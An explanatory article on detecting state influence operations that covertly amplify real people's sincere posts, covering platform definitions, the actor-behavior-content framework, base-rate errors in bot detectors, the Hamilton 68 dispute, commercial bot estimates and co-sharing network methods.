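# Detecting state influence operations that amplify sincere domestic voices

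## What it means for a state to amplify sincere voices

An influence operation is an organized effort by a state, or by proxies working for it, to affect a public debate while hiding who is behind it. *Information Operations and Facebook* (Weedon, Nuland and Stamos, 2017), an early public account by the company's security staff, traces the practice back to the Roman, Persian and Chinese empires. Social media made it easy for operators to follow other countries' debates and join them under false names. Many operations invent both the person and the complaint. Others find a real person who already means what they say, perhaps a citizen or a journalist, and secretly help that person reach more people. These operations are harder to detect because their most visible part, the person's own speech, is genuine.

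Much of what the public knows about current operations comes from takedown reports, in which a company describes a network it has removed or banned. A typical example is Nimmo and Agranovich's *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From China and Russia* (2022), written for Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. It covers two unconnected networks. The Chinese network consisted of clusters of about half a dozen accounts each, which posted during working hours in China and drew few replies. The Russian network ran more than 60 websites that imitated news outlets such as *Der Spiegel* and *The Guardian*. The investigators gave each network's targets, methods and country of origin, and listed web domains and other traces that outsiders could check. In December 2022 they added the names of two Russian companies. AI companies now publish takedown reports too. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence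 operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts, probably Chinese, whose users wrote posts about American data centers and tariffs.

Meta removes what it calls coordinated inauthentic behavior, which it sums up as "coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal" with fake accounts at the center. Its fuller policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, requires that false identities be central and that the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. The policy applies regardless of content or ideology. When operators have co-opted a real community that had no part in the deception, Meta may remove the operators and leave the community in place. An earlier version also banned using inauthentic accounts to mislead people about a post's popularity. The current text drops that clause but still forbids deceiving users about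 the "identity, or origin of an audience." Meta would now have to use that wording, or another rule, against a network that only inflates a real person's numbers.

The term also covers much more than operations by foreign governments. Locals ran about half of the operations that Facebook removed between 2017 and 2021, according to company figures that USC (2021) reported.

### Four questions inside the word "fake"

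Weedon and colleagues complained in 2017 that people were using "fake news" for everything from factual errors and hoaxes to parody, opinion pieces and online abuse. Calling a campaign "fake" is ambiguous in the same way, because it combines four questions that can have different answers.

An invented example helps distinguish them. Carol Whitt, a retired school secretary in Ohio, posts a photograph of her January electricity bill to her ninety followers. The bill is $214, up from $161 a year earlier. She has changed nothing in the house, and she thinks the utility is gouging her.

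- **Speaker:** is the person real? Whitt is.
- **Message:** is it true, or at least sincerely held? The two figures are true. The gouging is her opinion, and she could be wrong about the cause, but she believes it.
- **Distribution:** do the people who seem to be passing the post along exist, and are they acting of their own accord?
- **Sponsor:** is anyone paying for or directing the effort, and can the audience tell?

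A fact-checker can look up Ohio electricity rates to learn about the message in Whitt's post, and a reporter can phone Whitt to learn about the speaker. Neither check covers the post's distribution or sponsor, which a state would hide if it wanted to use her post.

### Four ways to boost one complaint

Suppose that forty accounts, all run from one office abroad, repost Whitt's photograph within a day, each posing as an American with a painful bill of their own. The forty people do not exist, so the impression of agreement they create is false. Whitt's bill is still real, and so are the neighbors who see the post because of the boost and share it in good faith. In 2017, Facebook's security staff called this false amplification, and their definition included inauthentic accounts "amplifying sensationalistic voices over others." They added that most false amplification on Facebook came from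 people working in coordination rather than from automated accounts.

Before the 2024 election, Spamouflage, a Chinese state-linked network, attacked a congressman in a series of posts. Some genuine users engaged with the posts, and the network's bots then amplified that engagement. This is the Alabama case in *The State(s) of Foreign Information Operations* (Sikora and Schafer, 2025), which collects one case for each American state.

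Suppose a broadcaster openly owned by a foreign government shows Whitt's post in a segment on the hardships of American households. The choice of story is slanted, and the segment can fairly be called propaganda. But if the quotation is accurate and the ownership is plain, the amplification isn't covert, and the audience has what it needs to discount the segment. Facebook counted overt state media campaigns as influence operations in a 2021 threat report, which CJR's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021) discusses, but a definition that requires a hidden sponsor excludes them.

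Open and covert channels sometimes overlap. Nimmo and Agranovich found that Russian embassies' Facebook pages had amplified material from the covert Russian network a few times. State ownership can also become harder to see. Sikora and Schafer describe Maffick Media, a German company whose majority owner was a subsidiary of the Russian state broadcaster RT. After Facebook announced that it would label state-controlled media, Maffick's business moved to a new Delaware company owned solely by a former RT journalist. The new company sued Facebook over the label, and the case was dismissed in 2021.

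The third route is through a paid commentator. For example, a man with 300,000 followers might read Whitt's post aloud and rage about it for ten minutes after a front company paid him to cover energy prices that month. He may believe every word, and he may not know whose money it is. Commentators often take sponsorship, and the payment would not mislead his listeners if it were disclosed. Because it is concealed, they think he chose the subject himself. In 2024, US prosecutors alleged a broadly similar arrangement in the case of Tenet Media, a company that hired established American commentators with money from RT. The payments can be tiny. Sikora and Schafer report that a registered Russian agent in Australia paid an American influencer $100 to post a video of supposed voter fraud in Georgia. In that case the message was also false, and the influencer did not know he was serving a Russian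 operation.

The last route leaves almost nothing for the public to see. A stranger claiming to be a mother in the next county writes to Whitt privately, calls her post brave, asks for more, and suggests that she speak at the utility's next hearing. Nobody pays Whitt. She is the only person deceived, and only about who is asking and why. If she goes to the hearing, she says what she thinks, under her own name, to people who chose to come. OpenAI found operators trying something similar. They posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States and used ChatGPT to write messages to a YouTuber that encouraged a former Chinese police officer to talk about American policy failures. The company thought the tactic was new.

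Operators also combine routes. In 2022, a Shanghai marketing firm advertised on a freelance site for a journalist to cover a religious freedom summit in Washington for $1,500, according to an investigation by the security firm Mandiant that Sikora and Schafer summarize. A 24-year-old Baltimore musician took the job, unaware of the client's links to pro-China operatives. The client then asked him to stage a protest too. Few people came, but the firm still promoted its protests with bot accounts and a press release that a newswire carried to legitimate American outlets.

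### Actor, behavior and content

Researchers often sort the evidence about a campaign using the framework in *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019). The actor is whoever knowingly runs the covert effort. Behavior means the techniques that enlarge it, from automated accounts to paid engagement, which François says share the purpose of letting a few people seem to have the impact of many. Content is the posts themselves. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) applied the framework to recent campaigns that rely on AI-generated material.

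For an ordinary hoax, an investigator can start from the content, the behavior of the accounts spreading it, or the actor behind it. In François's example from September 2014, a set of Twitter accounts reported toxic fumes from a chemical plant in Louisiana. There were no fumes, and officials soon recognized the hoax from its false content. The accounts' coordinated behavior became clear later, and confirming the actor, a Russian company called the Internet Research Agency, took a few more years.

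The words of Whitt's post are the same whether forty operated accounts share it or none do, so reading it can't separate the two cases. The evidence has to come from behavior (who shared the post, when, and what else those accounts share) and from the actor (logins, payments, private messages). Facebook took a similar view of content in the 2021 report that CJR discusses. It said its staff had seen deceptive campaigns reuse real people's posts to build an audience, and had seen real people unwittingly post memes that operators had made.

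This shift puts anyone outside the companies, such as a citizen, a reporter or a university lab, at a disadvantage, because they start with content, the evidence that matters least. François pointed out that every user can see content, but the platforms hold far more of the evidence about actors and behavior than anyone else, and some of their terms of service block research that might uncover more.

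The framework fits boosted speakers imperfectly in one respect. The people who wrote the Louisiana hoax posts worked for the actor, whereas Whitt is separate from the actor and may never have been in contact with it. François's actors act "knowingly and with clear intent," which rules Whitt out. This is easy to forget when her name appears in a diagram full of operated accounts. After the 2020 US election, Facebook acknowledged, in a passage that Engadget quotes, that it was hard to separate covert operators from the "unwitting people they co-opt" and from domestic influencers who happen to share their interests.

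Coordinated behavior can also be innocent. Shannon McGregor, a University of North Carolina researcher quoted by CJR, called enlisting supporters for coordinated social media efforts "a routine campaign practice." If a consumer group emails its members asking them all to share Whitt's bill on Tuesday, the posts will look coordinated because they are. Brookings' *Adding a D to the ABC disinformation framework* proposes a fourth letter, for distribution. François had already placed amplification under behavior, so the addition mainly changes the emphasis, but that emphasis is right when the speaker is sincere.

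### True material and the intent to harm

The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* classifies the information instead of the campaign, based on whether it is false and whether the person sharing it means harm. Misinformation is false information that someone shares without meaning harm. Disinformation is information that someone knows is false and shares to cause harm. Malinformation is genuine information that someone shares to cause harm, often by making private material public.

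Whether the forty accounts spread malinformation by reposting Whitt's bill depends on the definition. Under the Council of Europe's definition, they did if the operators meant harm. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) limits the term to true and often private information that someone deliberately leaks to inflict damage, which excludes the repost because Whitt published the bill herself. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026) requires personal harm through prejudice, hate speech or harassment, which is absent here. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) used a broader definition that covers material "based on fact, but used out of context to mislead, harm, or manipulate." Under that definition, the answer depends on what the proper context of an electricity bill is.

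A House committee report quoted by The Daily Signal objected that CISA's definition of malinformation lets the government decide what context is adequate, and so object to speech that is true. The columnist Jacob Sullum, writing in Reason (2023), described malinformation as speech that is "true but inconvenient". Facebook had attached a "missing context" warning to his column on the evidence for mask mandates. FIRE, a free-speech organization, argues more generally that letting government decide which speech is fit for the public will probably make the problem worse.

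The category does have a clear use. Weedon and colleagues described operators who stole private emails in 2016, set up websites to host them, and created fake personas to draw attention to them. The theft and the damage would be real even if the emails were authentic. Applied to a public complaint, however, the label wrongly places the fault in the statement rather than with whoever hid their role in spreading it. Whitt's sentence would count as harmless on her own page and malign on an operator's, and a moderator who acted on the label would be tempted to delete the sentence. It is more accurate to call the post a true statement that someone covertly amplified.

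### Why operators look for real grievances

Local officials could debunk the Louisiana hoax, but Whitt's bill is real, and another will arrive next month. OpenAI wrote in its June 2026 report that foreign operations have long tried to "latch onto existing local issues and sincerely held beliefs" because these lend credibility and can deepen division or distrust. Amplifying sincere voices also has practical benefits. Facebook observed in its 2017 paper that material from fake accounts can spread through authentic networks, and that groups that begin with fake members can become self-sustaining once real people join. When a company later removes the fake accounts, the real members and their grievance remain.

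The Soviet Union was amplifying sincere voices long before social media. It funded the World Peace Council, which campaigned against Western nuclear weapons from 1950 onward and attracted scientists, clergy and trade unionists, many of whom feared nuclear war without any prompting. In the 1980s, East Germany secretly supported Generals for Peace, a group of retired NATO officers who opposed new American missiles in Europe. Markus Wolf, the former head of East Germany's foreign intelligence service, acknowledged this after the Cold War. In 1983, the FBI concluded that the Soviets were trying to influence the American campaign for a nuclear freeze but did not control it.

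## Why the usual signals miss real speakers and flag innocent ones

An investigator who suspects that someone is covertly boosting Carol Whitt's post about her electricity bill will probably begin with the checks that exposed earlier operations. The investigator will look for a profile picture that was taken from someone else or generated by software, an account only a few weeks old, odd English, copied text, false claims, and posting that follows office hours in another country. These checks work well when the account that wrote the post is fake, but Whitt passes all of them. The investigator then has to examine the accounts that shared her post, where some of the checks still work and others lose most of their value because a repost contains so little.

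| Signal | Whitt's own account | The forty operated accounts that reposted her | Innocent people with the same trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen or generated profile picture | Her own photograph | Still useful | People who hide their faces for privacy |
| Recent creation date | Years old | Useful if many accounts date from the same few days | Newcomers who joined because of the controversy |
| Language errors | Nothing unusual | Absent from plain reposts, possible in replies and profiles | Immigrants, and anyone typing in a hurry |
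| Copied text | She wrote it | Meaningless for reposts, useful for replies | Campaign members who paste a shared message |
| False claims | The figures are true | None, unless the accounts add their own | People who are honestly wrong |
| Foreign working day | Ohio evenings | Useful with enough timestamps | Night-shift workers, expatriates, early risers |

Signs of a false identity are the most reliable of the usual signals because they concern who is sharing the post. If a supposed Ohio plumber's profile photo also appears on a Brazilian dentist's website, somebody has lied about who owns the account, whatever it reposts. An account's creation date is weaker evidence. Forty accounts created in one week in March are suspicious, but an old creation date doesn't show that an account is genuine. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne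 and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that documented many existing accounts abruptly changing identity and purpose.

Investigators can learn almost nothing from language errors or copied text when accounts only repost. Whitt wrote the words, and every copy matches because a repost reproduces the original. Both signals become useful if the accounts add replies. Forty replies that share one peculiar sentence need an explanation, though a consumer group that gave its members a script would produce the same pattern. Fact-checking the post doesn't help, because the bill is real.

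Posting hours are useful in principle but easy to misread. Nimmo and Agranovich noted them for the Chinese network they described in 2022. In *Beyond Content*, Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) studied 12,064 Reddit users active between 2015 and 2018, including 99 accounts that Reddit had linked to the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company behind the chemical plant hoax. The 99 accounts were busiest between 12:00 and 14:00 UTC, which the researchers interpret as an effort to reach Americans early in the morning. But that was also 3 to 5 p.m. in St. Petersburg, where the company had its offices, so an ordinary office shift would produce the same peak. Many Americans are also online at that time.

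Schneider and colleagues had more success with how users behave. They estimated whether each user tended to start a thread, comment, reply or wait, given what had just happened to their earlier activity. They trained classifiers to separate the Russian accounts from ordinary users. The best classifier that used only these habits scored 94.9% on macro-F1, a measure that combines missed accounts with false alarms and gives both groups of users equal weight. A classifier that used the users' text scored 91.2%. With only each user's first three actions, the behavior classifier scored 91.4% and the text classifier 74.2%.

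That is encouraging for cases like Whitt's, where the text is no use. But many of the Russian accounts stood out because they started conversations. In the largest group, of 50 accounts, the typical account devoted about 85% of its activity to new threads and almost never replied. Accounts that only boost other people's posts would not start threads. Another 18 of the 99 accounts behaved much more like ordinary users. The 94.9% score therefore comes from one company's accounts on one platform and may not carry over to an operation that mostly reposts.

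Ariyarathne and colleagues measured how much Twitter accounts' habits change over time. They wrote each account's history as a string of symbols (T for a post, r for a repost, p for a reply, a dot for a long pause), cut the string into segments, and scored each segment from 0 to 1 on how much it differed from what came before. Human accounts mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.3. Bots tended either to repeat themselves almost exactly or to change drastically.

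The results for state-linked campaigns were less clear. Accounts within one campaign closely resembled one another, which suggests that investigators should compare accounts as a group. Yet in two of the four largest campaigns, labeled Venezuela and Uganda, the accounts' patterns of action differed little from those of ordinary accounts active on the same topics at the same time. The researchers note that some campaigns employ real people. The official Fox News account showed the repetitive pattern of automation, although its ownership is public and using scheduling software isn't deceptive.

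### What a ban on fake accounts does not reach

An investigator who has established who is boosting Whitt may still find that the platform has no rule to apply. Meta's rule applies only to false identities, so it covers the forty operated accounts but not the foreign broadcaster or the paid commentator, who both speak under their own names. A rule against undisclosed sponsorship might apply to the commentator, but the platform would need evidence that he was paid, and his video contains none.

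Volunteers are an even harder case. Suppose a retired engineer in Indiana admires the foreign government, follows its channels and reposts whatever they recommend, including Whitt's bill. He increases her reach just as an operated account would, but he is a real person who is unpaid and sincere. A rule that covered him would have to forbid people from agreeing with a foreign state or taking its suggestions. It would also catch many people who had reached the same opinions on their own. It therefore seems better to leave volunteers like him outside the rules.

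Alethea's *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026) describes state media, covert operations and AI-generated content farms adding to genuine local opposition to American data centers in the first half of 2026. A ban on fake accounts would apply to the covert operations but not to the openly run state media. An investigator could therefore correctly report a large foreign contribution to a debate while a platform correctly reported few violations.

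Enforcement can also go too far, as when Facebook removed a 2018 protest event that real activists were helping to organize alongside a page run by an influence operation. It helps to keep separate records of which accounts broke a platform's rules, which belonged to the operation, and which only shared the same material.

### Why a good detector can flag mostly innocent accounts

The opposite error is to mistake real people for part of an operation. Renée DiResta, who studied platform takedowns at the Stanford Internet Observatory, warns in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* against using foreign involvement as an excuse to dismiss genuine American opposition. She says some people on the left did this with "Russian bots" after 2016. Even careful investigators can make this error, for a simple arithmetic reason.

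Suppose 1,000,000 accounts take part in a debate and a foreign state operates 200 of them. A detector catches 95% of the state's accounts and flags 1% of the innocent ones. These figures are illustrative.

- Operated accounts flagged: 0.95 × 200 = 190
- Innocent accounts flagged: 0.01 × 999,800 = 9,998
- Precision: 190 ÷ (190 + 9,998) ≈ 1.9%

The list has about 53 innocent accounts for every operated one. Catching more operated accounts would barely help, because a detector that found all 200 would still have a precision of only 2.0%. Lowering the false positive rate would help much more, but even at about 0.019%, or roughly one mistake per 5,300 innocent accounts, half the accounts on the list would still be innocent.

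The same errors distort any estimate of an operation's size. The detector would flag 10,188 accounts, about 1% of the debate, when the true share is 0.02%. If the state shut down its operation, the detector would still flag about 10,000 accounts. Over time, changes in the number of flagged accounts would mostly reflect how many people had joined the debate.

Published accuracy scores can hide this problem, because test data usually contain a much larger share of operated accounts than a real debate does. In the Reddit data that Schneider and colleagues used, 99 of the 12,064 users were Russian accounts, about 0.8%, or 41 times the share in the invented debate. On data with that mix, the same imaginary detector would flag about 94 operated accounts and 120 innocent ones, for a precision of 44%. The scores themselves may also be unreliable. Chris Hays, Zachary Schutzman, Erin Walk and Philipp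 Zimmer, whose research MIT Sloan describes, found that the high accuracy reported for third-party bot detectors came from limitations in the data used to train them.

A second test can help a great deal if it relies on different evidence. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would keep about 180 of the 190 operated accounts and only about 100 of the 9,998 innocent ones, raising the precision to 64%. Independence is hard to achieve, though. A retired man who reposts political news from breakfast to midnight could fail both a test for heavy posting and a test for long hours because of the same habit. Investigators can also start with a smaller pool in which operated accounts are more common, such as accounts that repeatedly share the same posts.

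### Hamilton 68

The best-known dispute over whether a measure of foreign influence included ordinary people concerns Hamilton 68, a public dashboard that the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a group at the German Marshall Fund, ran from August 2017 to December 2018. The dashboard tracked 600 Twitter accounts that the Alliance described as linked to Russian influence efforts, and showed which hashtags, topics and links were most common or rising fastest among them over the previous 48 hours. The Alliance kept the accounts' names secret, saying that naming them would make their users change their behavior and that it did not want to accuse even one account wrongly.

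According to *The Methodology of the Hamilton 68 Dashboard*, the Alliance's researchers chose the accounts from three networks, each containing thousands of users. One grew out of openly pro-Russian accounts, another out of users who spread disinformation in step with the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, and the third out of apparent bots that boosted accounts reflecting Russian themes. The researchers scored users on how much they interacted with the rest of their network and how closely they resembled the accounts at its core, then used the scores to pick the final 600. The list deliberately included accounts that the Russian government probably controlled, volunteers, and heavy users who might not know they belonged to any pro-Russian network.

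The Alliance believed the list was at least 98% accurate, which left up to 12 accounts that "may not be relevant." But relevance is a far looser standard than state control. By that standard, an American who constantly and sincerely shared stories that RT also favored would count as a correct entry, so the list could have been 98% accurate and still have consisted mostly of people like the engineer in Indiana.

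Many news organizations nevertheless used the dashboard as evidence of what "Russian bots" were promoting. Examples include stories about the aftermath of the Parkland school shooting and about #ReleaseTheMemo, a campaign to publish a Republican congressional memo on government surveillance.

The dashboard had to request data from Twitter, and in late 2017 Twitter's staff used those requests to work out which accounts it was following. The journalist Matt Taibbi made their findings public in January 2023, when he published internal emails in Twitter Files' *Move Over, Jayson Blair* (2023) and a longer Racket News article with the same title. The staff counted 644 accounts, of which 86% were English-language and only 36 had registered in Russia. Many of those 36 had ties to RT. Most of the other users appeared to be "legitimate people," largely in the United States, Canada and Britain. Between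 a fifth and a third of the accounts were spammy or nearly inactive, with little reach, and the staff saw no sign that these were boosting the real users.

The staff concluded that the accounts were "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots." Yoel Roth, who later led Twitter's trust and safety team, wrote that the dashboard "falsely accuses a bunch of legitimate right-leaning accounts of being Russian bots." Roth wanted to tell the Alliance that Twitter would release the list if the Alliance didn't. Colleagues urged caution about confronting the Alliance publicly, and Twitter's spokespeople instead tried to steer reporters away from the stories in private, with little success.

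Taibbi is hostile to Hamilton 68, which he calls a scam, and he acknowledges that a third party searched Twitter's files for him and may have left material out. The registration figure is also weak evidence by itself, since Russian operators posing as Americans would have had reason to register their accounts outside Russia. The people he interviewed are harder to dismiss. They included Dave Shestokas, a Chicago lawyer who had written a book about the US Constitution and said, "How I made a list like this is incredible to me." A few interviews cannot establish what share of the list was innocent, but they are consistent with what Twitter's staff found.

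The Alliance replied in *Fact Sheet Hamilton 68 Dashboard 2017 2018* that it had never called all the accounts Russian or automated, and that it had repeatedly told reporters the list included real users and many accounts outside Russia. It added that some of the supposedly ordinary people had contributed to RT or worked for outlets that Russian state media often promoted, although this did not make them knowing agents. The Alliance also defended its finding of a foreign presence in #ReleaseTheMemo. Data that Twitter released almost a year later contained more than 5,000 mentions of the hashtag by accounts the company had tied to foreign operations. But the Alliance's own analysis at the time had put the Russian-linked share of engagement at "a very, very small percentage."

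The published methodology supports the Alliance on the main factual point, because it disclosed that the list was mixed. It is less convincing on how carefully anyone checked the names, because it described a manual review of the final list, while the later fact sheet says the team did not individually review or verify all the accounts. Taibbi, in Racket News' *Responding to Hamilton 68*, maintains that the project falsely presented real people's opinions as Russian influence activity.

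The more serious problem was that the dashboard had no comparison group. If half of the listed accounts belonged to very active American conservatives, whatever conservatives were discussing that day would top the dashboard, with or without Russian help. To find out whether Russia was pushing a hashtag, the researchers needed to compare its use by the listed accounts with its use by similar conservatives not on the list. The Alliance acknowledged that the dashboard did not analyze how a hashtag spread across Twitter as a whole. Because the account names were secret, outsiders couldn't make the comparison either. The replacement, Hamilton 2.0, follows only accounts that openly belong to states or state-backed outlets.

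### Commercial estimates of fake activity

Several companies now estimate how much of an online controversy is fake. In November 2026, WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026) reported one company's analysis of the Georgia governor's race. The company classed as many as a quarter of replies on X as inauthentic at times during the campaign.

A dispute over a restaurant logo the year before shows how hard these numbers are to interpret. In August 2025, the American chain Cracker Barrel dropped the man leaning on a barrel from its logo. After an angry reaction and a fall in its share price, the company soon restored the old logo. PeakMetrics, a company that tracks online narratives, examined 52,000 posts on X from the first 24 hours and found bot-like signs in 44.5% of them. PR Daily (2025) reported that about half of the outcry was fake, but explained in the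 same article that the 44.5% included posts that only might have come from bots.

Other firms reported different figures. Cyabra's *How Fake Profiles Amplified Cracker Barrel's $100M Logo Crisis* classified 21% of the profiles in the discussion as fake. Consultants hired by Cracker Barrel attributed 32% to 37% of the critical activity to fake accounts, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story quoted in investingLive's *Bots create a viral narrative that shapes opinions of real people* (2025). These figures do not necessarily conflict, because a small share of profiles can produce a large share of posts. But none measures how many customers disliked the new logo.

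PeakMetrics' figures also show why copied text is a poor sign of fakery. It reported that 70% of posts calling for a boycott used identical phrasing, but it considered only 49% of boycott posts likely to be fake. If both percentages describe the same posts, at least 21% of the boycott posts used stock phrases without looking fake to PeakMetrics, since people who join a boycott repeat its slogans. PeakMetrics accepted that bots "did not originate the dissatisfaction" but said they "manufactured its scale."

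Graphika's *Don't Blame It on the Bots* argues that influential real people usually drive backlashes against brands and that bots join in once a story is moving. The bots can make a backlash look bigger without changing what anyone does. Graphika also sells online analysis, so it is criticizing its competitors, but its objection to blaming bots is sound. A company cannot tell from a count of bot posts how large the backlash would have been without them.

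An estimate also needs a baseline. Dan Brahmy, Cyabra's chief executive, told GZERO Media that fake accounts typically make up 4% to 8% of an everyday online conversation. Cyabra's 21% for Cracker Barrel is well above that range, but a reader would need the false positive rate to know how much of either number is error. Estimates also depend on definitions. The Indiana University researchers who built Botometer, a widely used bot detector, wrote for Nieman Lab (2022) that people use "fake accounts," "spam accounts" and "bots" interchangeably, though the terms differ.

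The Express Tribune's *Nicki Minaj's social media reportedly amplified by 18,000 bots* (2026) reports that Cyabra judged 18,784 of the profiles it examined around Minaj's political posts, or 33%, to be fake, with about 85% confidence. If that means that 15% of the flagged profiles were genuine, Cyabra labeled about 2,800 real people as fake. Black Enterprise reported that the firm's researchers had noticed accounts repeatedly posting nearly identical praise, which devoted fans also do. IBTimes UK's *Over 18,000 Bot Accounts Allegedly Boosted Nicki Minaj's Pro-Trump Posts on X* quotes Cyabra's Brahmy as saying that real people were behaving just as one would expect in a coordinated campaign.

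Critics of Taylor Swift reacted angrily to a similar estimate in December 2025. *Rolling Stone* had reported a study by Gudea, a small monitoring firm, of the arguments that followed Swift's latest album. Some people, including Black women who had criticized the album as racist, took the story to mean their complaints came from bots. Gudea had found that most users behaved normally and that criticism of cultural appropriation was authentic. The *Rolling Stone* reporter also said many people made the harsher accusations in earnest. But few readers saw those qualifications once the headline spread.

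Jessica Maddox, who studies social media at the University of Georgia, thought some of the activity did look inauthentic. But she criticized Gudea for publishing no detailed method, no breakdown by platform and no sample posts, according to a Verge article reposted as Digitpatrox's *A vague study on Nazi bots created chaos*. Gudea had collected 24,679 posts from 18,213 users and attributed more than a quarter of the discussion to the 3.77% of users whose behavior it considered unusual. If that quarter refers to the posts in the sample, about 690 users wrote roughly nine posts each, which a keen fan could do in an evening. Gudea also looked for automated timing and repeated messages, but it published too little for anyone else to determine which users were fans and which were bots.

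## Mapping which accounts boost the same people

An investigator can learn almost nothing about an account from one repost of Carol Whitt's electricity bill, but can learn more from a few months of its reposts. Suppose the forty accounts that shared her bill also shared the same little-read complaint from a rancher in Texas and the same video of a council meeting in Arizona. It would be odd for forty strangers to keep finding the same obscure posts by chance. Researchers look for this pattern by building a co-sharing network, a graph connecting accounts that repeatedly share the same posts or links.

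Many versions follow a recipe from Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*. The researchers assume that genuine users act somewhat independently, so they treat a surprising lack of independence as evidence of coordination. For reposts, the recipe goes like this:

1. List the posts that each account reposted, and drop accounts with too few reposts to judge. Pacheco and colleagues dropped those with fewer than ten.
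2. Give each post a weight that shrinks as more accounts share it, because it isn't suspicious for two people to share what everybody is sharing.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of weighted lists. It runs from 0, when two accounts have nothing in common, to 1, when their lists match.
4. Keep only the strongest links. Pacheco and colleagues kept the top 0.5%.
5. Group the accounts that are still linked into clusters.
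6. Read the clusters' posts and profiles by hand.

A post's weight is usually ln(N/n), where N is the number of accounts in the data and n is the number that shared the post. In a data set of 1,000 accounts, a post that 5 of them shared has a weight of ln 200 = 5.30, and a post that 500 of them shared has a weight of ln 2 = 0.69.

The similarity score for two accounts is the sum of the squared weights of the posts both shared, divided by the product of the lengths of their two lists of shared posts. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. In each pair in the table, each account shared five posts, three of which the other also shared.

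| | Three rare posts in common, two different viral ones each | Three viral posts in common, two different rare ones each |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in common | 3 × 5.30² ≈ 84.2 | 3 × 0.69² ≈ 1.44 |
| Each full list | 84.2 + 2 × 0.69² ≈ 85.2 | 1.44 + 2 × 5.30² ≈ 57.59 |
| Similarity | 84.2 ÷ 85.2 ≈ 0.99 | 1.44 ÷ 57.59 ≈ 0.03 |

Without the weights, both pairs would score 0.60.

An operation could escape notice because of the same arithmetic. If all forty accounts share Whitt's bill, its weight falls to ln 25 = 3.22, so a post counts less when an operator assigns more accounts to it. If the bill is the only post that two of the accounts have in common, and each has also shared four obscure posts that the other hasn't, their similarity is only about 0.08. The method therefore works best when operators use the same accounts for one speaker after another. Even then, operators can lower the similarity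 by having each account repost other material. Two accounts with three rare posts in common score 0.20 if each also reposts twelve rare posts that the other doesn't.

The cut in step 4 determines how much an investigator has to read, but the number of links that survive it doesn't measure coordination. In the example, the 500 accounts that shared one viral post alone form 124,750 pairs with something in common. The strongest 0.5% would include more than 600 links even if nobody had coordinated.

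### A residents' group gets the same score

Suppose that Whitt and four neighbors start a page about the utility. All five repost the page's notices of upcoming hearings, which nobody else in the data shares, along with whatever is going viral that week. Each notice has five sharers and a weight of 5.30. Two neighbors who both repost the same three notices, and who each repost two viral posts the other doesn't, score 0.99. The two operated accounts got the same score, because the calculation uses only the lists of posts, and both pairs' lists overlap in the same way.

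Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues collected 11 million tweets from the month before the 2019 UK general election (*Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election*, 2020). They compared the 10,782 accounts that had retweeted the most, which made up 1% of users and produced 44% of retweets. They gradually removed the weaker links between accounts and tracked which clusters held together, to avoid dividing accounts into coordinated and uncoordinated at an arbitrary threshold. A cluster with a coordination value of 0.9, for example, largely survives when only the strongest tenth of the links remain.

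Nizzoli and colleagues found seven clusters of accounts in the 2019 UK general election. The Labour and Conservative clusters each had a tight core surrounded by many loosely linked supporters. The tightest cluster, with a coordination score of about 0.9, consisted of campaigners against the loan charge, a tax on a form of disguised pay. Another, at about 0.8, belonged to Backto60, a campaign by women born in the 1950s who had lost out when the state pension age rose. Nizzoli and colleagues describe both groups as activists, so an investigator who started with the most tightly coordinated accounts would have looked at domestic campaigners first.

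Checking for automation wouldn't have ruled out coordination by these accounts or any others. The researchers found almost no relationship between coordination and either Botometer scores or Twitter suspensions. Pacheco and colleagues likewise found that most of the coordinated accounts looked human in two of the three cases they could check.

Pacheco and colleagues' case studies include groups that were probably innocent. On one day before the 2018 US midterm elections, their largest cluster consisted of 404 accounts that had used identical sequences of hashtags. All of them posted through Backfire Trump, an app that sent messages to the president about gun deaths on behalf of its users. In a study of tweets about the White Helmets, a Syrian volunteer organization that disinformation campaigns had targeted, the co-repost method found one cluster of the group's critics and another of its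 supporters. The researchers say the method can't establish intent or authenticity, and they recommend inspecting the clusters by hand.

An inspector might begin by looking at whose posts a cluster boosts. Whitt's neighbors share notices about their own utility and probably know whoever writes them. An operation that searches for grievances it can use would boost people with no connection to one another, such as a retired secretary in Ohio and a rancher in Texas. A national consumer group might boost the same two people, but it would normally do so under its own name.

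In *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media*, Hristakieva, Cresci and colleagues (2021) tried to separate harmful coordination from other coordination by measuring how much propaganda each cluster in the UK data spread. That could help when operators write their own material, but when they boost a sincere speaker, the measure would mostly reflect the speaker's style. Whitt could make her descriptions of the utility's greed sound more like propaganda than anything an operator would write.

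### Reposts, links, hashtags and replies

Investigators can build the same kind of network from other shared behavior. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes an existing toolkit that looks for accounts that retweet the same tweet, post the same or similar text, share the same link or reply to the same tweet. Timing can make a match stronger evidence of coordination. In earlier work on the White Helmets, Pacheco and colleagues linked accounts that had retweeted the same tweet within ten seconds after it appeared.

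For years, people outside the platforms could not tell how well these methods worked because they did not know which accounts belonged to influence operations. Twitter changed that by publishing the tweets of accounts it had removed as part of state-linked operations. In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023) used 49 million tweets by removed accounts and tweets by ordinary accounts active on the same topics. They built a separate network for each of five behaviors: sharing the same posts, sharing the same links, using the same sequence of hashtags, quickly reposting the same users, and writing similar text.

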